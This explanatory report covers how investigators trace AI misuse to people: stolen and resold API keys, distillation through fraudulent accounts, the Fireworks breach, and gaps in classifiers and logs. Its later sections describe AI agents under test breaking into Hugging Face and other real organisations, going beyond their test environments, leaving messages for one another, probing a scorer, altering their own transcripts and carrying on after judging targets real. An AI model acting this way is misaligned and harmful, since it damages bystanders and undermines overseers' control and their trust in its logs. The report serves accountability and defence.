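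The purpose of a biology request can be unclear even when nobody is red-teaming. Anthropic told the New York Times that research into a new vaccine could look a lot like work on a weapon, according to Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*. In May, Anthropic's biological classifier flagged a request to have Claude write a grant application for gain-of-function research on the chikungunya virus. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities, sometimes including the ability to spread or cause disease. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, described such situations as "incredibly nuanced".

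In the chikungunya case, the flag reached Anthropic, so staff could look into it. A grant application also describes a project and usually names an institution, and an investigator can check both. On the feedback platforms during those eleven months, the same request would have left no flag, and a red-teamer who made it could have cited the assignment as an explanation.

### Anthropic's case that the harm was small

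Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, citing the review and the mostly short conversations. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, length matters because meaningful help with a biological weapon takes sustained, repeated interaction over weeks.

thezvi agrees that long use is probably riskier but doubts that a single exchange is harmless. Someone trying to make a weapon may be stuck on one particular step, and one good answer could get them past it. If so, the length of a conversation is a poor measure of how much it helped.

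A worker could also have spread weeks of questions over a hundred short conversations, none of which looked sustained on its own. The 133 million exchanges average about 2,660 for each of the 50,000 people, or roughly eight a day for eleven months, and many workers must have been well above that average. To test for this, Anthropic would need to group the transcripts by worker and read each group in order. The accounts of the review do not describe such a step.

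Anthropic is probably right about the outcome, though mainly because few people want to build such weapons, a point thezvi makes about biological risk in general. An attacker also had no obvious reason to expect that a labelling job would give them access to an unfiltered model, although a worker who asked a few forbidden questions might have discovered this. The review provides some further support for Anthropic's conclusion, mostly for the traffic outside red-teaming.

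Anthropic wrote that the discovery pointed to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", according to The Next Web. This is a reasonable inference, because a fault that suppresses its own warnings is unlikely to be found through them, and a company may have far more such faults than it has found. In its first Risk Report, published in February 2026 while the warnings were still going unrecorded, Anthropic had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk. The company has since revised its February rating for known chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low".

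thezvi thinks this is the right thing to worry about, and draws a practical conclusion from it. If someone claimed to have got past the classifiers, thezvi would see a good chance that they had used a route the classifiers didn't cover, rather than a jailbreak, which is a form of words that gets a harmful request through. An investigator who finds no flags against an account therefore needs to confirm that the classifiers were running on that route before treating the account as clean.

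### From a transcript to a worker

The public accounts show that Anthropic could sort the flagged transcripts into those from its own teams, those from red-teaming and the rest, so it must have been able to match each transcript to a team, a project or a type of task. They do not show whether it can tie the transcripts to named workers.

A platform that pays its workers almost certainly records who did which task, if only under an ID number. To trace a transcript to a named worker, an investigator would need that number to be stored with the transcript, or a reliable way to match the transcript to the task records by time. The vendor would also need to have kept its list of numbers and names, possibly for many months after the worker left.

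The name on the list could still be false, because vendors whose screening could not stop a CB-1 threat actor may not have checked identity documents carefully either. If the name is false, the payment records might be a better lead than the personnel file, since someone had to receive the wages.

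## Stolen keys and resold access

When somebody steals a company's API key and sells the use of it, the people who send the requests have no connection with the company, unlike the workers on the feedback platforms, who had signed up with a vendor that paid them. The seller may have the only list of these users. Security researchers call this theft LLMjacking, after large language models (LLMs). Sysdig, a security company, defines it as the unauthorised use of cloud-hosted models through compromised credentials, APIs or exposed servers. Researchers published the first documented cases in mid-2024.

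### How the trade works

Most of the stolen credentials come from customers who exposed them by accident, for instance in published code or inside a phone app, according to Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*. A thief checks that a key works and then uses or sells it. Many keys end up with a reseller who runs a proxy, a server that accepts requests from paying buyers and forwards them to the host with a stolen key attached, so the host bills the customer whose key was stolen.

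Different people may handle each step. In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) describe a campaign in which their team's honeypots, decoy systems that record whoever attacks them, recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026. According to Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks*, three linked actors found the exposed servers, checked the access and sold it. An investigator who identifies the seller may therefore not have found the thief. The honeypots recorded people looking for access, so they don't show who was buying it.

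Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published on 2 November with Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, gives a broader account based on break-ins at finance, retail, technology and transport companies in the Americas and Asia Pacific. Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, reports that fraudulent charges sometimes passed $100,000 in a day. One reseller ran up almost $1 million in model costs on a victim's account while charging its customers about $60 a month for unlimited access. The researchers call such services "LLM Mixers" because they bundle many stolen keys behind one gateway.

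### Behind the victim's account

According to Anthropic, a thief can sell a stolen AI credential, use it for computing power at the victim's expense, and hide their identity, because the activity appears under the legitimate owner's name.

The host or the victim can often find the stolen credential quickly. Several companies in the Mandiant cases had never switched on the AI services that the intruders used, so any charge was suspicious. But one intruder kept creating service accounts in the victim's cloud and deleting them soon afterwards. In that case, an investigator needs records of the deleted accounts to identify the credential, and whether those records are available depends on the cloud platform's log settings.

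Misuse is also harder to attribute when the key's owner uses the same models every day. In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist, whom Anthropic tracks as GTG-50029, attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen keys, and the requests blended in with the owners' traffic. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

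The host's records may not show how many people used a key. In one of the Mandiant cases, the intruders' access produced more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, or over 17 a second. A single program could make that many calls, and so could about a thousand buyers, each running a software agent that made one call a minute. An investigator would want the reseller's records of logins and payments to distinguish between these possibilities.

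Purpose is also hard to establish because buyers with quite different aims share the same key. A harmful transcript is evidence about whoever sent that request, but it provides very little evidence about the other buyers. People on a reseller's customer list may also be victims. GTG-50021, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly passed its customers' requests to a different model, while its software stole their Anthropic credentials for sale to other resellers. Any later misuse of those customers' accounts was probably by someone else.

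### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

Microsoft's investigation of a group it calls Storm-2139 did lead from stolen keys to named people. In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that somebody was using customers' API keys for its Azure OpenAI Service, which runs OpenAI's models, to make images that broke its rules, many of them sexual images of celebrities. The details come mainly from Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), which contains one side's allegations before any trial.

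Microsoft soon established that thieves had taken the keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. It did not know exactly how they had obtained all of the keys, but it could still investigate by studying the two tools that used them. Buyers typed a description of an image into a program called de3u, and a proxy forwarded the description to Azure with a stolen key.

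The proxy also logged buyers' text prompts and saved the resulting images on a rented Amazon server in Virginia. This gave the reseller its own copy of the evidence, possibly a better one than the host's, because the proxy had to return each image to the buyer who requested it. The complaint describes what the server stored but doesn't specify whether Microsoft obtained the contents. Microsoft could have learned much of what the complaint describes from the proxy's source code, which was in online repositories.

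Microsoft filed suit in a federal court in Virginia on 19 December 2024, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). CyberScoop reports that it sued ten people it could identify only by their websites and tools. Suing unnamed people is useful because a court can order other companies to hand over records about them (discovery). The court also allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group relied on.

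The seizure and the court papers, unsealed in January 2025, led members of the group to turn on one another. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) reproduces some of the posts that followed on channels the company was monitoring. An anonymous poster wrote that "Fiz", the alleged creator of de3u, had leaked his first name through his accounts on coding services, and another post linked to a LinkedIn profile. Suspected members also emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame others. One email named "Drago" as a seller of Azure access, and another listed several aliases and described a proxy with more than 3,500 users.

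An anonymous accusation from a rival is poor evidence by itself, because the writer may want revenge or may be diverting attention, but it is more useful as a lead. It gains some independent support if a coding service has an account in the same name with a consistent registration address and login history. The complaint attributes its identifications to "investigation and discovery" but does not specify which record confirmed which name. The posts and emails probably helped, though how much is unclear.

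On 27 February 2025 Microsoft named four people. The table lists everyone the amended complaint describes.

| Alias or label | Alleged role | How far Microsoft publicly identified them |
|---|---|---|
| Fiz | Controlled de3u's website and code | Arian Yadegarnia, Iran |
| cg-dot | Maintained a version of the proxy for Google's cloud | Ricky Yuen, Hong Kong |
| Drago | Had proxy sites and stolen credentials | Alan Krysiak, United Kingdom |
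| Asakuri | Controlled proxy sites and stolen credentials | Phát Phùng Tấn, Vietnam |
| Doe 2 | Had access to the proxy tool | A person in Illinois, name withheld |
| Doe 3 | Had links to a website that the scheme used | The alias "Sekrit", apparently in Austria |
| Does 4–7 | Bought access and made prohibited images | Four aliases |
| Does 8–10 | Used the access, apparently without making prohibited images | Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark |

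All four named people allegedly built or supplied the service rather than just buying access. Suppliers have to publish code, rent servers, register websites and attract customers, and each of these leaves records with a company that a court can order to disclose them. A buyer might leave little more than an alias and a network address. If the emailed figure of 3,500 users was right, and any of them could have made a given request, the uncertainty about who made it would be about 11.8 bits, compared with 7.6 for the 200 workers in the invented example. There would also be no shift roster to narrow down the candidates.

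Microsoft had also identified two people in Illinois and Florida, but it withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It was preparing referrals to police in the United States and abroad. The complaint links only one of the four named people, Yadegarnia, to a numbered defendant in the original suit, so Microsoft may have found the other three after it filed that suit.

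### Copying Claude through fraudulent accounts

A buyer who sends millions of requests is easier to recognise than one who pays $60 a month. Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting Claude's answers in bulk to train their own models in a post titled *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026). It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of nearly 700 each.

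Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers used proxy services that ran large numbers of accounts and replaced any that Anthropic banned. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers. When a key is stolen, the real customer it belongs to can help an investigator, but the customer record for a fraudulent account may be entirely false.

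| Developer | Exchanges | Evidence that Anthropic cited |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, request metadata that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata, infrastructure, timing that fitted its public product plans |

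Some of this evidence links accounts to each other, and some links them to a company. If forty accounts use the same payment card and send similar requests at coordinated times, one operator probably controls them, but the pattern doesn't identify the operator. Anthropic had to connect its own records to outside information to name DeepSeek. The most specific evidence was the request metadata, the information that accompanies a request's text. Anthropic did not publish the metadata or explain which parts identified the researchers.

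When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. This is only modest evidence against MiniMax, because any reseller's customers might want the newest model. The match with MiniMax's product plans is harder to explain as coincidence. A rival could in principle have forged metadata to incriminate the company, but it would also have had to pay for 13 million exchanges and time them to fit those plans.

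Anthropic wrote that it had attributed each campaign with "high confidence", in some cases with support from industry partners who had seen the same actors on their own platforms. When TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, none of the three developers had responded publicly or to reporters. Their silence is weak evidence for or against the accusation, since a company might decline to respond whether or not it was true.

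Outsiders can check the release dates and public staff profiles, but they can't compare them with the traffic, which Anthropic has kept private. OpenAI gave a congressional committee a similar account of DeepSeek's employees, according to Just Security. That account makes the charge against DeepSeek more believable, but it concerns OpenAI's models and can't confirm a count of exchanges with Claude. Anthropic also competes with the developers it accused, and in the same post it used the findings to argue for export controls on chips. The companies it named were probably involved, because many kinds of evidence implicate them. The exact counts are less certain, because when a proxy network mixes its customers' traffic, it is easy to attribute an exchange to the wrong customer.

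The September report describes much larger campaigns by seven Chinese developers and gives counts for five of them, over different periods. The daily averages below assume that "between May and July" means all three months.

| Developer | Exchanges that Anthropic attributed to it | Period in 2026 | Approximate daily average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
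| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The copying attributed to DeepSeek over two weeks in July was about eighty times the total for the campaign Anthropic had reported in February. DeepSeek may have expanded its copying, or Anthropic may have become better at finding it.

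Some of the fraudulent accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so linking an account to one company did not show who was behind all of its traffic. Developers could also get Claude's answers without sending any requests. SenseTime bought recorded conversations from data vendors, who had got them from services that people used to reach Claude. The host's logs would lead to whoever made the original requests but would not record the later sale.

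According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi, so the customers did not know they were using Claude. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in one ten-day period. One customer uploaded surveillance footage of a person in Chengdu and asked whether the person was behaving abnormally. Anthropic judged that this customer was probably affiliated with the Chinese army.

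A customer who thought they were using Kimi wrote that request, and Moonshot sent it to Anthropic with a credential from a fraudulent account. The customer wanted to analyse footage, while Moonshot wanted an answer to pass on and possibly to train on. An investigator who read only the transcript could easily have concluded that a Chinese military user had deliberately got round Anthropic's ban.

### How Anthropic words its confidence

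Anthropic's wording in the September report varies with the evidence. The company attributed the copying campaigns to specific developers with "high confidence". For a Russian espionage operation, it wrote only that its attribution was "consistent with public reporting" that linked the actor to the hacking group Midnight Blizzard. This claim is weaker and relies partly on other people's work. Anthropic described the ShinyHunters affiliates as "suspected" and the operators of a Chinese espionage campaign as "likely residing" in Changsha.

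Attribution usually becomes less certain as investigators move from an account to the people who ordered the work. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to one operator's account and then to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. It also found signs that the material served somebody with a stake in the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo, but it could not confirm which customers had paid for it. In the Chinese espionage case, it identified two operators as undergraduates at a university in Hunan, but their identities alone did not establish who, if anyone, was directing them.

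Anthropic does not attach probabilities to phrases such as "high confidence", so a reader can't tell whether that allows for one error in ten cases or one in a hundred. Nor can a reader check the record without knowing which cases turned out to be wrong. Outside confirmation helps more than the wording. An investigation of a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic began with a tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner, whose reporting independently confirmed the identities of the people involved. Because those researchers had evidence from outside Claude, their agreement is stronger evidence than a second review of the same logs would be.

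### The Fireworks AI breach

Fireworks AI runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). On 6 October 2026, it discovered that somebody was using its internal credentials without permission. The intruder had reached settings for customers' evaluation jobs, including API keys and tokens that customers had stored there, according to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), which draws on the companies' notices.

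Fireworks initially reported no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' datasets or models. A month later it disclosed that the attacker had taken billing information and, for a limited number of customers, secrets, data and incomplete model weights. A second break-in had occurred on 24 October, through another company's cloud that hosted Fireworks' research machines. Fireworks' first announcement and Anthropic's early statement about Mythos Preview both came while investigators were still working.

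Uber had set up a cloud environment containing driver's licence data for its vendor Fireworks. On 7 October, a day after Fireworks had discovered the misuse and begun containing it, somebody used Fireworks' valid credentials to read that data. By Uber's account, its alerts did not go off. Fireworks warned Uber on 9 October, and Uber cut the connection. The investigation did not determine until 13 October that the intruder had used the credentials to access Uber's data, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen In Data Breach* (2026). *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses* (Lilly, 2026) reports that the theft affected more than 149,000 people.

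Uber's systems may have raised no alert because they were mainly checking for unauthorised credentials. Fireworks had permission to enter that environment, so a login with its credentials would have looked like ordinary work. An alert for unusual volume might have caught the theft if Fireworks normally read a few hundred records a day, but not if it regularly processed the whole collection. A check on network addresses would have helped only if the intruder was working from outside Fireworks' own machines.

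At Cursor, which makes a coding tool, the intruder used more than one credential. David recounts that a key Cursor had issued to Fireworks gave access to stored records from coding agents. Some of these records still contained other credentials, which led to a tampered version of an extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Cursor's marketplace cache served the tampered version for about 11 hours on 29 October. An investigator starting from the extension would have to work back through the credentials in the records to the key Fireworks held, and none of the rightful holders of these credentials would be the attacker.

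Notion, which makes workplace software, had trouble establishing whose data the intruders had taken. On 2 November Fireworks told Notion about a small exposed dataset, which turned out to contain synthetic test data. Four days later Fireworks warned that customer data might be involved, and on 8 November it confirmed which data was affected. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) describes the exposed chat transcripts as "unattributable" for the vast majority of affected workspaces, because they weren't labelled by writer or workspace. Notion still contacted the affected customers and let them retrieve their own data, presumably by matching the transcripts against records that Fireworks didn't have.

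*Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) reports that Fireworks attributes the attack to a financially motivated group that steals model access for resale, but has not publicly named the group. That motive explains the theft of API keys much better than the theft of driver's licences. The group may have taken anything it could sell, or someone else may also have had the credentials. David notes that none of the companies' public statements confirm that a single intrusion caused the incidents at Uber, Cursor and Notion.

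## Intrusions by models under test, and how they were traced

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, although nobody had ordered them to. Anthropic then searched the records of its own tests and found that Claude models had also broken into real organisations, from test environments that an outside evaluator had built. Meta has also disclosed that its models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

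In such a case, an investigator still starts with credentials and network traces and works back along an access chain. But the chain ends at a run, which is one attempt by a model at one test task. The investigator has to find that run among many thousands and then establish which organisation started it. Purpose also has two parts, the tester's instruction and the model's conduct. OpenAI had asked its agents to write working attacks on test programs, which is ordinary safety research, but the agents' conduct would look like a crime if a person had done the same.

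### From Hugging Face's logs to OpenAI

Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack without knowing who was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an autonomous agent system that had carried out many thousands of actions over a weekend. The company had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It suggested that the model might be a hosted one whose safeguards someone had bypassed, or an open-weight one, which anyone can download and run without restrictions. Both guesses were wrong, because the models were running inside OpenAI, which had deliberately reduced their safeguards for the test.

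The investigators first tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they looked like an attacker's. Hugging Face instead used an open-weight model on its own servers.

OpenAI's account comes mainly from the technical report it published on 26 August. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data. (The blogger Willison lists this contact under 16 July.) On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. Staff linked the activity to a run of ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws, but had no reason yet to connect it with Hugging Face.

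On 20 July, OpenAI and Hugging Face linked the agents to an intrusion at Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff found that the agents had been storing files in somebody else's account at an outside service, and that the files included Hugging Face credentials. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the intrusion. It had also come across the same storage account and the network name of an OpenAI server.

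The matching credentials alone would have been fairly weak evidence. The agents had found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset, where another thief could have found them too. The login for the storage account had also leaked publicly. The server name was more specific because it belonged to OpenAI, and all three would be very unlikely to match by coincidence.

Luck played some part in tracing the breach. The alert on 19 July came from agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, which OpenAI describes as separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Without that alert, OpenAI might have continued for some time to see itself only as a customer worried about the breach. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), the company did not realise that its test was connected to the breach until it contacted Hugging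 Face about the exposed credentials.

OpenAI's first public account was less clear on this point. In a passage about the attack on Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI (2026) wrote on 21 July that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The team did find something internally, but six days after the intrusion had ended, and it needed Hugging Face's help to understand it. In Security Affairs, Paganini (2026) summarises a Reuters report that OpenAI noticed only after Hugging Face had contained the threat and somebody had alerted the FBI. The dates in OpenAI's later report fit that version.

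OpenAI had also missed earlier chances to intervene. On 27 June, almost two weeks before the attack, an alert led its staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were leaving messages for one another on an internal server. The staff had traced the activity to the right test but misjudged how serious it was, and those on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. Tracing the activity to a particular agent would have been harder, because OpenAI had given many of its test workloads the same credential for that server. It removed the credential from new workloads in early July, after agents had taken control of the server.

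### Other people's accounts

The agents attacked Hugging Face not only from OpenAI's network but also through an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, was running on Modal's servers. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, told Fortune (2026) that the customer had left open an address through which anyone on the internet could run code, and that nobody had breached Modal's own platform.

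Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, from one unnamed source, that the application was tied to CyberGym, the project behind ExploitGym. Modal would not comment, but OpenAI's technical report later identified the application as CyberGym's. An investigator who followed the traffic back from Hugging Face would have reached Modal and then its customer CyberGym. Because the intruder had taken datasets that appeared to contain solutions to CyberGym's tests, the investigator could easily have concluded that CyberGym was involved, when it was another victim.

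*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach) reports that Hugging Face had to correct what it had published about third parties on 30 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a version explicitly stating that OpenAI ran the test on its own infrastructure and that ExploitGym's maintainers had no part in operating it.

It is unclear what credential, if any, the agents needed at Modal. OpenAI's report describes the application as open to anyone without a login, but its timeline mentions an API key for it, which Willison calls weak. Without a login, the application would have had no account name to record. If the customer or Modal kept a log of incoming connections, it might still have led back to OpenAI's network.

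Some of the best evidence came from the same application, where Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs while it was fighting off the intrusion. It used them to reconstruct about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, and matched these against its own platform's logs. A victim rarely gets an agent's logs, because they normally stay with whoever operates the agent.

OpenAI eventually found that its models had used four outside accounts, each on a different service, during the incident. The models used one as a relay and another for storage, and only read data from the other two. Each account belonged to a bystander whose name might have appeared in a victim's logs. Chocron and colleagues cite this case to support their proposal to plant marked text for an attacking agent to read.

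### What the agents were after

Hugging Face inferred from the stolen files that the agent had been trying to cheat on its test by taking the solutions. Three researchers with access to the agents' transcripts reached a somewhat different conclusion in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two were from METR, an AI evaluation organisation, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the models wrote before acting, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

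According to METR, the agents seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. They already knew how to produce the secret strings that would count as correct answers. But they expected the scorer to check how they had got the strings, which OpenAI's scorer apparently did not do, so stolen answers would have seemed of little use to them. Hugging Face could not have known the agents' aim from its own logs, and its inference from the missing files was sensible.

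METR also counted about 700 agents that took part in the attack, whereas Hugging Face's reconstruction refers to "the agent". A victim can count actions and network addresses but cannot tell from them how many separate runs were involved. The transcripts are also imperfect, because agents had altered small parts of about 7% of those that METR examined, although OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its monitors read.

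OpenAI let the researchers visit three times, for six days in total, and gave them unredacted transcripts, but kept the right to remove non-public information from what they published. Their remit did not cover OpenAI's own investigation. METR's work therefore supports the account of what the agents did, but the account of how OpenAI made the connection on 20 July is still the company's own. Hugging Face, the other party to that exchange, could have contradicted it.

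The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, saw no malicious intent by OpenAI. Schneier asked why the authorities were not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. He compared the case to the Morris Worm, a 1988 experiment that also got out of control. A prosecutor would have to consider what people at OpenAI knew and intended. The agents' reasoning is poor evidence of that, and the test instructions and the staff's messages about the June alert would be much more useful.

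### Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs

Anthropic began reviewing its own cybersecurity tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic examined 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Four hit the same organisation, so Anthropic counted three incidents, the earliest in April. It had identified all three by 24 July.

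All six runs used test environments from Irregular, a company that evaluates models for Anthropic. The model's task was to break into a fictional company's machines and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's instructions stated that there was no internet access, but there was, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Responsibility was therefore split between Anthropic, which wrote the instructions, and Irregular, which built the environments.

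On 27 July, Anthropic notified Irregular and tried to notify the three organisations. It reached two, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic had to find the victims from the attacker's records, the reverse of the Hugging Face case, in which a victim was looking for its attacker. If Anthropic had kept no transcripts, probably nobody would have investigated.

The table compares the transcripts with what the organisations might have found in their own records. The middle column is an inference from Anthropic's description.

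| Model | What the victim's records might have shown | What the transcripts added |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | Somebody took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data | The fictional target had the same name as the real company. In all four runs the model eventually wrote that the system was real, but it did not stop the attack for that reason |
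| Claude Mythos 5 | Somebody stole credentials by means of a malicious software package, published from a newly created account | The package was aimed at an invented company. The model wrote that publishing it on the real internet would be wrong, then decided that it was in a simulation |
| An internal research model | Somebody broke into a web application and then stopped | The model had scanned about 9,000 targets. It stopped because it had concluded that this one was real |

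The research model's victim could not have told from outside whether the intruder had stopped voluntarily, been blocked, or already taken everything it wanted. The security company that ran the Mythos 5 package would have had even less evidence. The package was online for only about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. An investigator could have traced it to a software registry account and a free email address, with no person behind either. The company became a victim by accident, when its scanner automatically installed the package to check it for malware.

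A transcript records what a model wrote but does not fully explain why it acted. In a later post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic was still unsure whether the models had knowingly ignored signs that the systems were real. To find out, it was rerunning the models with small changes to the test environment and studying their internal workings. The tester's instruction is easier to establish because the exact text the model received is on file.

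In August Anthropic found a batch of transcripts that its first search had missed, although the models in them also had internet access. One recorded a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. Anthropic disclosed it on 9 September and said it had missed the transcripts because it used an AI agent to search for relevant ones. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as before. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the wider search found no further cases.

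All four incidents arose in tests built by the same partner, Irregular, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. A problem at Irregular, or in how Anthropic worked with it, is therefore a better explanation than bad luck. The wider search makes an undiscovered fifth case less likely, but the first search had looked thorough too. Its weakness was in the choice of transcripts to examine, which readers could not have seen from the figure of 141,006 alone.

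### Keys and monitoring at outside evaluators

Anthropic's security work in the spring had concentrated on its own systems. In its post of 31 August it wrote that this work had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for the most part it had run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a review that sampled even a tenth of the runs would have had roughly an even chance of missing all six. (If it picked the runs at random, the chance is 0.9⁶, or 53%.)

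The same post listed practices that Anthropic had asked outside organisations to commit to if they test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. The organisations are to keep API keys outside the test environment, and that environment should normally connect only to the model's API. A model that gets out then has no key to take with it or leave where others could find it. Keeping the key outside also makes it better evidence of where a request came from, since a request that carries it should have come from the evaluator's own control software.

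The key still identifies only the evaluator. To find the run, an investigator would need a record of which run sent each request, and the published practices do not mention one.

Evaluators should also monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout each run. The monitor, which may be another model or a set of rules, should be given the test's limits so that it can alert a person and end the run if the model exceeds them. This would probably have caught the Irregular incidents, because a monitor with the list of permitted machines could have flagged the first connection to any other machine. Anthropic applies the same practices to its own tests and has added a classifier that blocks an attempted escape before the action runs.

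The practices do not specify how long an evaluator should keep its network logs. Anthropic found the January case about seven months after it happened. By then, an evaluator that deleted its logs after ninety days would have had none from January to compare with the transcript.

### The dispute over who may see the transcripts

Outsiders have had to rely on Anthropic's account for most of this. In July it promised to publish a lightly redacted transcript of the run that produced the malicious package. It withheld the other transcripts to protect the affected organisations, and promised to release them when it could.

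US Representative Greg Casar asked for the logs in a letter of 10 August. Anthropic replied on 24 August without providing them. In his second letter, dated 2 September, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient and listed the questions it did not answer. He asked what period and which kinds of test the 141,006 runs covered, and whether Anthropic could confirm that the three incidents were the only ones. He also asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed unexpected network traffic before 23 July, whether either company had collected network logs, and who was supposed to read them.

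A week later Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident, which justified the question about the other three. It had found the case in August, but it is unclear whether this was before or after it replied to Casar. Its post of 31 August does not mention it.

Anthropic's reason for withholding the transcripts is valid, because they contain stolen credentials and describe how to get into companies that may not have finished their repairs. But this reason applies mainly to publishing the full text. It does not explain why Anthropic could not tell Casar which months the review covered, or how often its models had acted outside their permitted environment in the past year.

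Casar also challenged Anthropic's claim that the safeguards on its released models would have prevented the incidents, calling it "an assertion no one outside Anthropic can evaluate" without the logs. He is right, because an outside researcher would need the logs to send the same requests to a released model and see whether its safeguards stopped them.

Anthropic responded to the demand for outside checking with a review by METR, which was to have access to all the transcripts and the models involved. This is a reasonable compromise, and METR's work at OpenAI shows that researchers can read such transcripts without publishing them. The plan has already had one unintended benefit, because Anthropic found the missing batch of transcripts while collecting material for METR. Casar asked whether Anthropic would publish METR's findings in full, and by what date.

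## What hosts' logs record and how long they last

Anthropic could find the January break-in seven months later because it had kept the transcripts of its own tests. Hosts usually delete business customers' API transcripts much sooner, often within 30 days, and some customers have an agreement that the host will not store them at all. Once the transcripts are gone, an investigator has at best a request log, which records details such as the time, credential and model but not the text.

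Samar Ansari's September 2026 survey, *Beyond Training*, rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or control the use of AI models after training, based on four companies' documentation. According to the survey, OpenAI keeps abuse logs for 30 days by default, and Google's data-access logs, which record who used a customer's cloud resources, are off by default. The technology for fifteen of the twenty methods is already in commercial use. Ansari adds that this readiness holds only if the company deploying the model cooperates and the user has low or medium capability. It therefore does not hold for a reseller that wants to hide its buyers.

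### Five hosts compared

OpenAI creates abuse monitoring logs for most uses of its API. They may contain prompts, answers and classifier results, and OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or someone could be harmed. This matches Ansari's figure, but 30 days is a maximum, so OpenAI may delete a log sooner. Retention also varies by API feature. A conversation saved through one feature lasts until the customer deletes it, and OpenAI keeps no content from audio sent for transcription.

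Some customers get OpenAI's approval for zero data retention, which keeps their prompts and answers out of the abuse logs. But OpenAI treats account details, usage figures and other metadata as "system data", separate from customer content, so an investigator can probably still learn which key sent a request and when. OpenAI's page gives no retention period for this data.

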